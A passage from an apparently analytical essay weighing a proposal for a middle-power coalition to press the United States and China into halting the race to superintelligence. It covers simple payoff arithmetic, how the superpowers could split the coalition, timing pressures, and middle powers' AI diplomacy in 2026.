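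Now suppose that isolation lowers the last holdout's payoff by 25. Racing alone then yields 55, less than the 60 from a joint halt, so once one superpower has joined, the other should follow. If the first can foresee this, it should join, since it will end up with 60 instead of 40. In this example, the last holdout does better by joining if isolation would lower its payoff by more than 20.

Joining first is still risky, because a superpower that stops will lose the race if its rival doesn't follow. To join first, it would have to be more than 67% sure that its rival would follow. If the coalition's sanctions already lowered each racing superpower's payoff by 10, that threshold would fall to 50%. A middle-power coalition could therefore help bring about a pact between the United States and China even if its sanctions were too weak to stop either one.

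The argument holds only if both superpowers prefer a joint halt to an evenly matched race and each can check that the other has stopped. The coalition must also keep up its sanctions, and these must hurt the last holdout more than it expects to gain by racing alone. That expected gain is larger if the holdout thinks catastrophe is less likely. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% instead of 20%, racing alone is worth 95, and the loss from isolation must exceed 35 to change its mind.

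The United States may be especially hard to isolate because it exports only about 11% of what it produces. If countries bought American goods and services in proportion to their size, a boycott by the five members would directly affect about 4% of American output. They would do more damage by also withholding supplies and investment. But the United States already accepts large costs to stay ahead in AI. Brookings expects five American technology companies to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, about 2% of the country's GDP, with much of that going to AI.

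### Picking off the members

The coalition would have to hold together while two much stronger countries tried to divide it. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht credits the plan for being honest about what stopping the superpowers would take, but he thinks governments would never accept it. It offers them no way to back out and rewards any member that defects. He also doubts that governments already struggling to protect their own interests would spend their limited influence on a global mission.

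Either superpower could undermine the coalition by drawing away one key member. Even in the group of five, if India or the EU left, the remaining members would fall below one of the thresholds. EU economic sanctions also generally require the unanimous agreement of its 27 governments, so a superpower could block or weaken them by winning over one government.

Washington has many ways to pressure or reward potential members. Brookings expects that even a modest effort by middle powers to build their own AI capacity could lead Washington to attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use security relationships to discourage participation. Washington would have more reason to do so if the coalition aimed to stop American companies from developing AI. Japan and South Korea rely on American forces for protection against China and North Korea, and most EU members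 rely on them through NATO.

Depending on another country for technology can be just as awkward. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's chips. If Japan joined an embargo, the United States could respond by refusing to supply the project.

Amadori, who co-wrote the plan, accepted that the superpowers could pressure members one by one and said the first version hadn't dealt with this. He suggested very heavy penalties for defectors. These might keep members in, but they would make a hesitant government less likely to sign. The penalty would also have to outweigh whatever a superpower offered, and a country that depended on American troops might fear losing them more than it feared the penalty.

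Amadori's stronger reply is that members must be deeply convinced of the danger. A government would be hard to buy off if it expected even the best outcome of the race to leave its country under permanent American control. This answers part of Leicht's objection, since joining would then serve the country's own interests. It also helps explain why middle powers might act before the superpowers do. Fear of human extinction could motivate any government, but middle powers have more reason than Washington or Beijing to fear American or Chinese domination.

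### Would there be time?

Isolation is least likely to work on a government that expects a decisive victory soon. A critic of the plan argued that if American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away, they would accept enormous economic losses for a chance to get it first. A government might tolerate a deep recession if it expected to dominate the world economy afterwards.

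Amadori called this reasonable and said it was why the plan included extreme measures. He said he would be surprised if governments could organise the coalition fast enough to avoid needing its escalating penalties. He thought that if the danger were closer, economic isolation could slow the superpowers' projects while middle powers prepared more serious military deterrence, which he thought had a good chance of working.

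The least reassuring part of the plan is that the measures most likely to stop a confident superpower are also the most dangerous for the countries that use them. Their governments would also have to agree to use them together. Leicht describes the approach as threatening to sabotage a former ally's critical digital infrastructure.

The authors therefore say that the agreement depends critically on timing. If governments join early, diplomacy and trade may be enough, because neither superpower yet feels close to victory. But the danger also looks more distant then, so middle powers have less reason to take the risk. The Montreal Protocol took more than 15 months to enter into force after governments adopted it. If superintelligence were two years away, the same delay would leave even a coalition that had already finished negotiating less than nine months for its sanctions to work.

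### What middle powers did in 2026

Middle powers are working together more than before, though mostly to build and use AI. In a January 2026 speech at Davos, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for closer coordination among them, according to the University of Bath's *The UK and Canada*. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* urged Britain and Canada to respond by putting AI to use faster.

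Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) describes Britain's plans to work with France, Germany and Canada. The minister, Liz Kendall, said this should not be seen as weakening Britain's close relationship with the United States. Britain evidently wanted to cooperate with its peers without choosing between them and Washington.

Tapscott (2026) reports in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* that Canadian foreign-policy experts urged Canada and the EU in October to outline a Middle Power Charter. At their summit in Montréal on 30 October, Canada and the European Union (2026) launched an "Alliance for the Future", which includes joint work on cloud services, computing infrastructure, data and AI models. This could make both less dependent on American companies, but it is a long way from an agreement to restrict trade with the United States.

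The record of alignment with Washington is stronger. Of the five possible members in the table's largest qualifying group, the EU, India, Japan and South Korea have joined the American initiative Pax Silica, and only Brazil has not. The EU joined despite initial opposition from France. In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), Chatham House says the United Arab Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence in exchange for American AI and huge investments in data centres. The UAE used its money and energy supplies to negotiate good terms. A country in a coalition against American AI would probably lose such terms.

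The United States also showed how easily it could withdraw such access. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts that in June, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users just after the company had offered its most advanced model to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. The government later lifted the restriction. The episode supports the plan's claim that middle powers depend on a superpower's goodwill, but they may respond by trying to secure their access rather than to end development. Winter-Levy suggests that some should use their positions in the AI supply chain to keep their access. A country can't easily use the same position to demand both the newest models and an end to their development.

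Restraint itself has some support. In September, world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race to superintelligence, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. Aguirre welcomed the calls but wanted practical solutions. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia then met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on nothing significant, in the judgement of The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026). That leaves room for other countries to take the initiative, though no group close to the 20% thresholds has committed to the plan's trade limits or sanctions.

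A serious AI accident might change governments' minds. Chatham House (2026) considers international coordination on AI currently close to impossible and advises states to prepare to act together after a crisis. Leicht also accepts that countries in the chip supply chain might try to halt AI development if the next few years went badly enough for them, although he calls using their leverage "economically suicidal". Middle powers could negotiate a text now and sign it after a crisis, but if the crisis came late, the leading superpower might already believe it was about to win.
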